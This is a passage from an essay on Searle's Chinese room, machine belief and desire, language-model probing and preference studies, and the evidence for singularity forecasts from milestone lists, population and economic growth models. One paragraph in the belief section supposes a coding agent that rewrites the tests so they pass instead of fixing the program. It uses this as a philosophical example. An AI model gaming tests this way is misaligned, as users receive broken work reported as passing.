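The same seems true of some states inside a computer. Suppose a program checks every minute whether a certain file exists, and changes its behaviour if the file disappears, even when nobody is watching. Someone chose to call the relevant voltage a 1, but the voltage would depend on the file whatever people called it. Searle is right that this dependence is not yet meaning, since a tree's rings depend on rainfall and a tree has no beliefs about the weather. But it shows that a machine's relation to the world doesn't depend entirely on how observers interpret it.

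Philosophers still disagree about the argument. White cites a review by Endicott, who found that Searle had made no convincing case against the view that the brain is a computer. McGinn (2014) praised the New York Review article for exposing a confusion between information that is in a thing and information that people project onto it. Selmer Bringsjord later tried to refute the article, and Pietarinen, in *What your computer still can't know*, tried to refute Bringsjord.

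### Which powers of the brain would a machine need?

In 1980, Searle answered the question of whether a machine could think with "obviously, yes. We are precisely such machines." But he denied that anything could think solely because it ran the right program.

In 2014 Searle used the artificial heart to explain the difference between simulating an organ and reproducing what it does. Engineers designed the artificial heart with computer models, which cannot pump blood, but the device itself can, even though it contains no muscle tissue. He argued that an artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce the causal powers of a real one, perhaps in quite different materials. He had made the same point about the stomach in 1999, saying that nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of digestion to digest a pizza.

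Some simulations, however, do reproduce what they simulate. A simulated calculation gives the right answer, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Searle would say that the answer exists only for the people using the machine. His opponents think that belief is more like calculation than digestion.

Another difficulty O'Gorman raises is that the artificial heart copies only some of what a heart does. It pumps, but it does not skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. Engineers could call it a success because everyone agreed that pumping was the power that mattered, but there is no such agreement about which powers matter for belief. If a belief is a state that guides action in light of evidence, a machine may need only the brain's ability to do that, but if a belief must be capable of becoming conscious, the machine needs whatever makes brains conscious.

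### What would count as a belief or a desire

One test case is a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, whose task is to make a program pass a set of tests. It runs the tests and gets an error message that a file called "settings" does not exist. It lists the contents of the folder, finds a file called "config", changes the name in the program to match, and runs the tests again. Did it believe that "settings" was missing, and did it want the tests to pass?

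Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Evidence produces a belief, which combines with desires to produce action. The error message put the agent into a state that, together with its task, led it to search the folder. That state is partly in the text of the session so far and partly in the network's activity as it processes the text. If it plays the role of a belief that the file is missing, it is one. The agent's desire is whatever keeps it trying new methods until the tests pass.

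A functionalist would not credit a program with a belief just because it behaved the same way. A script that listed the folder after every error, whatever the message, would have done the same thing at that point without any state that concerned this file. A programmer's belief that a file is missing is connected to thousands of others, such as beliefs about who might have deleted it, while a thermostat has one state and one response. Functionalists can deny that the thermostat has beliefs by requiring a belief to play a richer role, but deciding how rich is difficult, and they have no agreed threshold.

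Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, applies a similar idea to chess. Programmers let a chess program play many fast games against versions of itself and keep the settings that win. The program may develop a marked tendency to move both rooks to the c-file, one of the board's columns, in certain positions, although nobody programmed it to. Häggström allows Searle to call this a "z-desire", with z for zombie, a being that acts like a person but has no inner experience. The program then forms z-desires and makes z-decisions, but it still plays exactly the same moves.

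Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour. You assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, and nothing more is needed for them to be genuine. The best way to play against a chess program is to assume that it wants to win and has noticed your undefended queen, since nobody could trace its calculations in time. Similarly, an observer who attributes the belief and the desire to the coding agent can predict that it will look for the file and will stop looking if the user supplies one.

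Searle regards attributions of beliefs and desires to machines as metaphors. He wrote in 1980 that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because they naturally extend their own purposes to their tools. Dennett answers this well by pointing out that predictions based on such attributions succeed or fail regardless of what the observer would like. Anyone who had assumed that Deep Blue wanted to lose would have mispredicted nearly every move. A disadvantage of Dennett's view is that it gives the same verdict on two machines that behave alike for different reasons, even if one only looks up its moves in an enormous table.

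On dispositional views, to believe something is to be inclined, in many different circumstances, to act, speak and reason as though it were true. The single search of the folder is therefore weak evidence of belief. A better test would be to ask the agent where the file is, ask again in other words, and give it another task that depends on the file. If the agent reports that the file is missing but tries to open it ten steps later, it only partly has the belief. A desire would likewise appear as a steady tendency to choose one result over others.

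The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to feel, such as a readiness to be surprised if the file turned up after all. A machine without experiences would lack these dispositions, so on his account it could fit the pattern of belief only in part. Consciousness would then matter to belief, as Searle thought, but as one part of it rather than a condition for all of it.

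We can also use these views to identify which desire a machine has. Suppose the agent fails to repair the program and instead rewrites the tests so that they pass. A functionalist, a follower of Dennett and a dispositionalist would all say that the agent wanted the tests to pass and did not much want a working program. Searle would say that it wanted neither, and that only the user had a desire, which the agent failed to satisfy.

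### Looking for beliefs and preferences in language models

Researchers have looked for such states in language models. One method uses a truth probe, a simple statistical classifier. Researchers feed a model many true and false sentences, record the activity inside its network, and train the probe to tell true sentences from false ones by that activity alone. They then test the probe on new sentences. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that their probes averaged 71 to 83 per cent accuracy, depending on the model, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

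A high score can mislead. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes of this kind failed on simple changes, such as putting "not" into the sentences. The probes may have detected something that only happened to accompany truth in the training examples. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark therefore also altered the network's activity along the direction their probe had identified, and the model began to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. For a functionalist, this is much better evidence than a probe's score, because it shows that the state affects what the model does.

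Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for calling a model's internal state belief-like. It should usually be accurate, it should be consistent with the model's other such states, it should work the same way across different subjects, and the model should actually use it. A model that treats both a sentence and its negation as true fails the consistency condition.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied models' preferences by asking them to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 possible outcomes. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three such choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models' choices also fitted a single scale of value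 better than those of smaller models.

A model whose preferences are consistent across one kind of question may express different preferences when asked another kind. Ariba Khan and colleagues, also in 2025, tested models on questions about cultural values and found that their answers changed with the format of the question. A dispositionalist would conclude that some of these preferences are less stable than the low rate of circular preferences suggests. None of these experiments shows that a model will act on its stated preferences over a long task, where a desire would matter most.

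Searle could accept all of these results and still deny that machines have beliefs or desires. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his statement that the inner mental processes are what matter, and that without the right ones "the behavior that results is irrelevant". A model's choices between outcomes are behaviour, however consistent they are. A probe does look inside the model, but it finds a pattern of numbers that the researcher has labelled "true", and Searle would say that the label is the researcher's interpretation. The man in the Chinese room could calculate the same numbers by hand, and a probe would find the pattern in his notes, but he still would not know what any of the sentences meant.

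Evidence against Searle would therefore have to be of a different kind. Neuroscientists might discover which processes make a brain conscious, and engineers might then find those processes in a chip or build them into one. Or philosophers might show that a state can be a belief even if it could never become conscious. Neither has happened, and the experiments on language models do not bring either closer.

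These experiments can't refute Searle's claim, because it implies nothing about how a machine will behave. If two coding agents took the same steps and only one of them had real desires, no one could use Searle's argument to tell which. For this reason Hibbard and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply that the danger of a machine depends on what it does. Bostrom had said much the same in the book Searle was reviewing. In a note that Searle does not mention, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", whatever Searle thought, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns.

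## Do the shortening gaps reflect history or the way the lists are made?

Searle's argument about minds has no bearing on how fast technology changes. Korotayev fitted curves to the lists of major transitions, which do concern speed, and those curves reach infinity in 2027 and 2029. Critics reply that people would produce much the same lists and curves whether or not history was heading for a singularity.

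### The choice of events

The biologist PZ Myers objects that Kurzweil chose his early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's chart treats mammals, primates and humans as steps towards the singularity. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers points out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so cows were "tracking along with us primates" for the first few billion years. He asks whether cows were also heading for a singularity, and whether they still are.

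The published sources for the chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, support his complaint. For the period after the Cambrian explosion, they include papers on an early land vertebrate, an early relative of the mammals, the last common ancestor of living primates and a series of human fossils, but none on insects, birds or flowering plants. The biological half of the chart largely traces human ancestry. Biologists divide any species' ancestry into nested groups, and they have divided ours more finely the closer it comes to modern humans. The gaps also shorten towards the end of a cow's ancestry, which runs through vertebrates, mammals, hoofed mammals, ruminants and cattle, even though cows have no technology.

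Kurzweil could answer that we should follow the only line of descent that led to advanced technology. That is reasonable for a history of technology, but people chose this line because they knew where it ended, so its shortening gaps are poor evidence that evolution was speeding up towards technology.

The technological entries also depend on how events are grouped. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, criticizes Kurzweil for listing the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, although each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Listed separately, they would be about 15 years apart and would not fit the line. The post suggests that major inventions may have arrived steadily since the industrial revolution, one every 15 to 20 years.

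### How logarithmic axes produce a straight line

On Kurzweil's chart, the gap after an event can never exceed the event's age, because the next event has already happened. An event 1,000 years ago has a gap of at most 1,000 years, and one ten years ago has a gap of at most ten. On logarithmic axes, this upper limit is itself a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

The points need not lie near the limit, since a gap could be far shorter than the event's age. But a compiler who has room for 20 or 30 events and wants to include both the first cells and the Internet has to space the events more widely the further back they are. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), another blog post, shows that if every event is the same number of times older than the next, every gap is the same fraction of the event's age and the points form a straight line.

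Suppose someone compiling a list picks one event from each tenfold span of time before the present. The table shows such lists made in 2026 and in 1000, assuming that someone in 1000 knew the distant past as well as we do. The ages are rounded.

| Years before the list was made | Gap to the next event | List made in 2026 | List made in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 900 million | Many-celled algae | the same |
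| 100 million | 90 million | Spread of flowering plants | the same |
| 10 million | 9 million | Gorilla and human lines separate | the same |
| 1 million | 900,000 | Use of fire | the same |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | Shell beads | the same |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | Farming | the same |
| 1,000 | 900 | Movable type in China | Roman Empire |
| 100 | 90 | Television | Gunpowder |
| 10 | – | Computer beats a Go champion | Ruler of Kyiv adopts Christianity |

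Each gap is nine-tenths of the event's age and one-tenth of the gap before it, so both lists give the same straight line. The line comes entirely from the rule for choosing events and contains no information about the pace of history. Korotayev describes the pattern in Modis's list in nearly the same terms, saying that transitions come ten times as often for every tenfold step nearer the present.

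The people who compile these lists don't follow so strict a rule, but even very uneven choices can still look like a straight line on the chart. If an event is one and a half times as old as the next, the gap between them is a third of the older event's age. If it is ten times as old, the gap is nine-tenths. These fractions differ by less than half a power of ten, while the gaps on Kurzweil's chart range over about eight powers of ten.

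Even the constant in Korotayev's formula may mostly reflect the length of the list. Modis has 28 milestones, from the Big Bang, about 15 billion years ago, to 1995. If he had spaced them so that each was the same number of times as old as the next, measuring back from 2029, that number would be about 2.1. At each milestone, the time left until 2029 would then be about 1.9 times the gap to the next milestone, close to the 2.05 in Korotayev's fit.

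The pattern could still be real. If history had accelerated along a hyperbola, an unbiased list would also produce a straight line. But the way the lists are made can produce the same line without any acceleration, so we can't use it to decide between the two explanations.

### A singularity at whatever date the chart is drawn

Kurzweil's chart stops some decades before his book appeared. The blogger Kevin Drum (2005), writing for the Washington Monthly, extended the line to the month before his post and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used Drum's version in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that the same graph, drawn by Benjamin Franklin in 1800, would have put the singularity in 1800. *A Cute Gimmick* gives a list for 1906, when the printing press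 was 450 years old, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The post jokes that people were about to transcend biology around 1945, and that perhaps the atomic bomb was the singularity.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot continue into the future. He says the charts show only that change has accelerated. To make a forecast, he would use an ordinary time axis and look for reasons growth might hit a limit. He is right about the axes, but his answer means that a chart entitled "Countdown to Singularity" does not support any date for a singularity.

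The objection also applies to Korotayev's method, even though he has a computer find the end date. With C near 2, the end date falls about two gaps after the latest transition whose gap is known. A compiler who includes something important from each recent generation will therefore always get a date within a lifetime or so of the time he is writing. Henry Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921 from one of his calculations.

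Kelly goes too far when he suggests that accelerating growth must make the singularity appear to be "now" from every point in history. A real hyperbola has a fixed end date. If the curve for Modis's list were correct, a person in the year 1000 who used the same standard of importance would have found about one transition every 500 years, with none in many generations, and the trend would have pointed to a singularity a thousand years ahead. The singularity appears to be "now" from every point only if compilers relax their standard for the recent past.

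Kelly's argument is also only about rates. A reader of his essay, which he reposted in 2026, objected that a society can reorganize itself abruptly even if no point on a growth curve is special. Someone who appears to be Kelly agreed in a reply that such a change could come "any day now", long before any intelligence explosion.

### Denser memory of the recent past

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber looked at the most notable events in 40,000 years of human history, or 2⁹ lifetimes of about 80 years. The intervals between these events seemed to converge to zero within the next few decades, but he asked whether this was just a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

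*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) suggests that, as a general rule, both individuals and history books give equal space to intervals that grow exponentially longer the further back they are. A book might have one chapter on the last 50 years, one on the 100 years before that, and one on the 200 before that. Picking the main event from each chapter would then produce gaps that roughly halve towards the present.

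*Special Present fallacy* gives the example of someone in 1600, who would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth. A compiler today reduces that earlier century to "the Reformation", but gives separate entries to radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis accepts that each compiler's knowledge and specialty may bias a list of milestones, but he still treats the events as usable data.

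Kurzweil's best reply is that, although compilers disagree about details, "nobody thinks the Internet took a million years to evolve", and nobody thinks the Cambrian explosion took ten years (Kurzweil 2007). Memory affects how long we think a development took less than it affects the number of events on a list. Archaeologists have found stone hand axes of broadly similar design from periods hundreds of thousands of years apart, so the slow pace of change is not an illusion caused by forgetting. This is good evidence that technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but it does not show the shape of the curve in between.

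### Are fifteen lists fifteen witnesses?

Kurzweil used his fifteen lists to answer people who accused him of including only events that fit the line. Kurzweil (2006), a talk in which he gives the number as fourteen, says the compilers were not trying to prove or disprove his point and that most of them "did not even talk about acceleration". This answers their accusation but not Schmidhuber's explanation, which doesn't require any intention.

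Agreement between lists is strong evidence only if they would tend to go wrong in different ways. Fifteen thermometers in the same sunny window will agree and all read too high. Kurzweil's lists came from recent writers who had learned about the past from the same sciences and were summarizing an immense period for readers most interested in its end. Sagan's cosmic calendar, for example, compresses the age of the universe into a single year, so all of recorded history falls in the last few seconds. Sagan therefore added a more detailed calendar for December and an even more detailed one for 31 December. Magnifying the recent past in this way is enough to produce shrinking gaps, even though Sagan was not arguing for a singularity.

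Modis's way of combining lists may strengthen the pattern of shortening gaps. In the 2025 paper, as in his earlier work, he sorts events into time intervals that widen by a constant factor further back in time, and takes the peaks as his milestones. Two peaks cannot be much closer together than the width of an interval, so the smallest possible gap is larger for older milestones. The dates are also approximate. Modis dates a scattered cluster of 19 events, including the First World War, to 104 years before 2000, which is 1896.

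Panov's list is better support than another Western timeline because he used mostly Russian sources. But he too was looking back from around 2000 and covering four billion years in a few entries. Lists from different centuries would make a stronger test. If compilers in 1700, 1800 and 1900 had all obtained dates near 2029, Kelly's objection would fail. The little evidence available is mixed, since Adams obtained both 1921 and 2025.

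### Modis's failed-prediction test

Modis also thinks that the gaps have been shrinking, but he expects them to grow again. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and he defines importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. It follows that

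added complexity = constant / gap to the next milestone

Modis calculates complexity from the gaps between milestones and has no separate measurement of it. The gap after the industrial revolution was 125 years and the gap after DNA and the transistor was 45, so by his calculation the second cluster added 2.8 times as much complexity as the first. The complexity he assigns to the transistor therefore depends on when the Internet arrived.

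He fits two curves to these figures. One is exponential, with each milestone adding about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. The other is bell-shaped and shows the rate of logistic growth, which rises to a peak and then falls. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives the dates implied by each curve.

| Milestone | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
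|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis wrote in 2021 that five milestones should therefore have occurred in the previous 20 years, but none had. He said there had been many smaller advances, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

The exponential curve in this test grows by a constant factor with each milestone, whereas the one Kurzweil usually defends grows by a constant factor each year. The gaps between milestones therefore roughly halve each time, and the dates converge on about 2022. This makes the curve close to Korotayev's hyperbola, but with an earlier end date. Korotayev's own curve required only two milestones by 2021, in about 2012 and 2020. If the rate doubled every ten years, as Kurzweil claims, there would have been about three, starting from the rate on Korotayev's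 curve in 2000. If Modis is right that there were none, all three curves did badly.

Modis's case for the logistic curve is weaker than his case against the exponential one. He says the two fit about equally well except at the most recent point, so the choice between them depends heavily on a single gap. He also argues from theory that complexity rises and then falls, as it does when cream is poured into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before the cream mixes in and after it has fully mixed, and is most complex halfway through. But a cup of coffee left to itself is a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the sun, and Modis accepts that the evolution he studies took place in an open system. Even if complexity must fall eventually, this argument gives no reason to expect the peak in our lifetimes.

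### Does AI count as a milestone?

In 2025 Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a new milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet. An earlier paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, had suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

On his dating, AI arrived 14 years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted. His dates also show the gap shrinking rather than growing, from 45 years before the Internet to 28 years after it.

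Modis then fitted the logistic curve again, this time to 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI, and the predicted date of the next milestone moved to 2050–2052. In the earlier analysis, complexity peaked at the last of 28 milestones, the Internet. In the new one, it peaks at 13.75 on a scale that ends at 14, almost at AI. Because the peak has moved with the end of the list, Modis's slowdown always seems to begin now, and Kelly's objection to Kurzweil applies to him as well.

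No agreed authority decides which events count. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but his data consist mainly of four lists: Sagan's calendar, one by the biochemist Paul Boyer, one that Modis made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and one from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. Four scientists each suggested one or two additions. The first three lists come from his 2002 study, so they can hardly have included an event in 2023. The decision on whether to include AI therefore probably rested on ChatGPT's list, the few scientists' suggestions and Modis's own judgment.

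He may well be right about AI. But someone who expected acceleration could have filled his empty years with the smartphone in 2007, CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the first widely used messenger-RNA vaccines in 2020, while someone who expected a slowdown could treat language models as a late stage of the computer revolution and add no milestone. Historians may also need decades to see what mattered, as they did with the transistor. A fair test would need a standard fixed in advance, such as the share of jobs that a technology changes within ten years of its introduction.

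### Huebner's patent counts

Patent offices record inventions at the time, so their figures do not depend on what people remember later. In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner used patent records to argue that innovation had peaked long before and was declining. The number of patents per thousand technical workers, for example, peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since.

This ratio can fall while invention speeds up. If 1,000 workers produce 100 patents a year and, a century later, 10,000 workers produce 500, the ratio has halved but patents arrive five times as fast. A singularity depends on the total speed of change, and more workers can make up for falling output per worker, as they did in chip research.

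Patents are also an uneven measure of invention. A patent on a transistor counts the same as a patent on a bottle opener. Companies protect much of their software by secrecy or copyright, and changes in law or legal fees can alter the number of applications without any change in what people invent. The denominator, a count of technical workers, may also leave out the mechanics and farmers who received many nineteenth-century patents, which would make the early ratio look too high.

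Huebner also used lists of events in the history of science and technology, but he compared the number of events with the number of people and concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked more than a hundred years earlier. Kurzweil finds acceleration in similar material when he measures the gaps between selected events.

### How much the lists can support

The lists are fair evidence for the modest claim that change is much faster now than it was for most of the past, which is well supported even without them. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil uses them only to support this claim. They give almost no support to a singularity in 2027, 2029 or 2045. Compilers looking back from 2000 would probably have produced shrinking gaps whether technology was about to speed up sharply, continue at its present pace or slow down, so the gaps should hardly change anyone's estimate of which will happen.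 For the same reason, they give almost no support to Modis's forecast of a decline. Records of population and economic output are a better place to look for a curve, because nobody has to decide which events were important.

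## What population and economic output show

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published the best-known curve of this kind in *Science*. They calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

They collected 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years and looked for the curve that passed closest to them:

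N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The paper gave that date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent.

In most species, growth slows as numbers rise because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola.

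According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted people to control population growth, which they thought would require families to average just over two children.

They also calculated that, with population figures from their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. If so, Kelly's objection that the singularity always seems to be "now" does not apply to population, because Charlemagne's figures would have put it many centuries ahead.

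The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades the actual population was larger than the equation predicted. The bibliography on Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 *Science* item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who notes that the equation did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s.

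IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says that population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, while Korotayev puts the departure in the early 1970s. Both dates make sense, because the first refers to the size of the population and the second to its growth rate. The equation requires a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) in year t, which was 1.7 per cent in 1968 and 2.7 per cent by 1990. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and has since halved. It fell below the required rate in the 1970s, but the population stayed above the curve for about two more decades.

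Population grows when births outnumber deaths, and the equation holds only if this gap keeps widening. The gap narrowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space, and nothing in two thousand years of population estimates indicated that it would. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* reports a UN forecast that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

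### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola in 1993. Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. More people have more ideas, better ideas help them grow more food, and more food supports more people, who have still more ideas.

Suppose that P is population, A is the level of technology, and the amount of land is fixed. Let

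food = A × P^(2/3)

Twice as many farmers on the same land then grow only about 59 per cent more food. Food per person is A/P^(1/3). Kremer assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until food per person is back at subsistence level. P^(1/3) must therefore rise in proportion to A, so population's percentage growth rate is three times technology's.

If each person has the same chance of finding an improvement that helps everybody, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Call that rate gP. Then

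growth rate of P = 3gP

This is hyperbolic growth, with k = 3g. Under the weaker assumption that each person adds a fixed amount to A, rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate is proportional to P^(2/3), and population still becomes infinite at a finite date.

Kremer tested the idea on world population estimates and on societies that lost contact with each other when the seas rose after the last ice age. The societies that began with more people later had more advanced technology and denser populations. Eurasia and Africa were ahead of Australia, which was ahead of Tasmania. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on world totals, but it involves only a handful of societies, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

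Economic output can rise faster than population once people produce more than they need to survive. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) assumes that this surplus per person is proportional to population. The total surplus is then proportional to population squared, so if population follows 1/(t* − t), the surplus follows 1/(t* − t)². The model covers AD 1 to 1973, when world output did rise roughly with the square of population.

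Kremer's loop depends on people turning extra income into more surviving children, as they did for most of history. Roodman notes that in the last century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. Since the 1960s this has weakened the link from output to population, which is why the failure of von Foerster's forecast matters for forecasts of economic growth.

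### Hanson's three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of steady growth rates with abrupt changes between them. He fitted three exponential curves to output over the last two million years and called them hunting, farming and industry (Hanson 2000).

| Mode | Doubling time | Compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 280 times faster |
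| Industry | 15 years | 60 times faster |

Hanson's paper puts both jumps at more than a hundredfold, which implies that his industrial mode will eventually double output in less than nine years. He found that the change to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced hunting, while the change to industry was more gradual because industry worked alongside farming.

Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought this could happen within the next century if the next mode resembled the earlier ones. Two years earlier, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list, had given a wider range of one month to four years and suggested that the change might come within about 50 years.

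The forecast rests on two transitions, which are too few to show whether there will be a third or how large it would be. Hanson's curves also describe when growth changed without explaining why. Farming and industry had quite different causes, so the next mode would need its own cause, which the curves do not identify.

The output figures also depend partly on the population figures. Hanson mostly used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who noticed that between about 1850 and 1950 population growth had a simple relation to output per person. DeLong used this relation to estimate output for periods with no direct evidence. For those periods, an error in the population estimates also produces an error in the output estimates.

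### A model that allows for chance

Roodman designed his model to account for the plagues, wars and lucky inventions that make economic output deviate from any smooth curve. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The first, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is simply 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The last is $73.6 trillion.

In Roodman's model, output grows at a rate that can rise with its size, and random shocks raise or lower output at every moment. A shock has lasting effects because a richer economy grows faster. Roodman estimated the strength of this feedback and the size of the shocks from the data, then ran the model thousands of times. Some simulated histories took off by 3000 BC, and others had not taken off by AD 5000. Most of the real figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

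Nearly every simulated history eventually reached infinite output. In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, the median date was 1527. In those starting from 2019, it was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never reaching infinite output was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model has the right form. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047 as the median.

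Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each period from earlier data. He fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the industrial revolution began faster than the model predicted. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the growth before each date. After 1990, four results in a row fell at low percentiles. The model therefore fits the whole of history well but predicts poorly in the two most relevant periods, the last great acceleration and the present.

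Roodman's other argument is theoretical. In the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, technology improves at a constant rate that the model does not explain. Roodman asked what would happen if people could invest in technology as they do in factories. Suppose that an economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling everything multiplies output by nine, to 36, so output grows faster than in the first generation, when it rose fourfold.

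If technology improved only at a fixed rate, growth would settle at a constant rate. Roodman therefore concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain than constant growth, which requires assuming that wealth does not affect the pace of invention. He does not expect infinite output, because people take time to adopt inventions. When he added natural resources that growth could use up to his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the economy is unstable, and considers AI the most likely route to another explosion.

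### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and for most of history these models rely on estimates by scholars who had little evidence. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas of population history is a common source, as jokingly admitting that they had pulled numbers out of the sky, though "not often".

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined these sources and found very little support for long-run hyperbolic growth. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Scholars may also have filled gaps in the data with their own assumptions about population growth, so a curve fitted to their estimates would partly reflect those assumptions.

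Even if the figures are accurate, they do not rise as the theory predicts. The growth rates in this table are calculated from the series that Jones (1999) took from Kremer for *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*

| Period | Population, in millions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
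| AD 1000–1200 | 265 to 360 | 0.15% |

If population growth rose with the number of people, it should have been faster in the first millennium AD than in the thousand years before, but it was only about a third as fast. Shocks such as the fall of Rome might explain this, and so might bad data. The economic historian Angus Maddison puts the population in AD 1 at 231 million, over a third more than the 170 million used here. With his figure, growth over the next thousand years falls to about 0.014 per cent a year.

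Garfinkel prefers the view that growth was slow until the industrial revolution and then changed in character. Most prominent economic historians agree with him, as far as he can tell. The revolution began in Britain, although China was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, which is hard to explain if invention depends on population size. Much of China's earlier growth came from new crops, terraced hillsides and drained marshes rather than from better machines. Before people learned to use coal on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much each person could produce.

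The first of these objections doesn't rule out Kremer's theory if ideas spread between countries and chance decides where a breakthrough happens. According to Garfinkel, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of Roodman's simulations. With that much randomness in a model, its supporters don't need to explain why growth took off in Britain around 1800. But the model is also hard to refute, because there is only one history to test it against.

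In a reply to Garfinkel's forum post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures before 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. But he thought the alternative, a series of separate exponential curves, was a poor fit for the data after 1500, which are the best available. Such a series has more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so it should fit better. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a messy transition over several centuries to look like a neat sum of exponentials.

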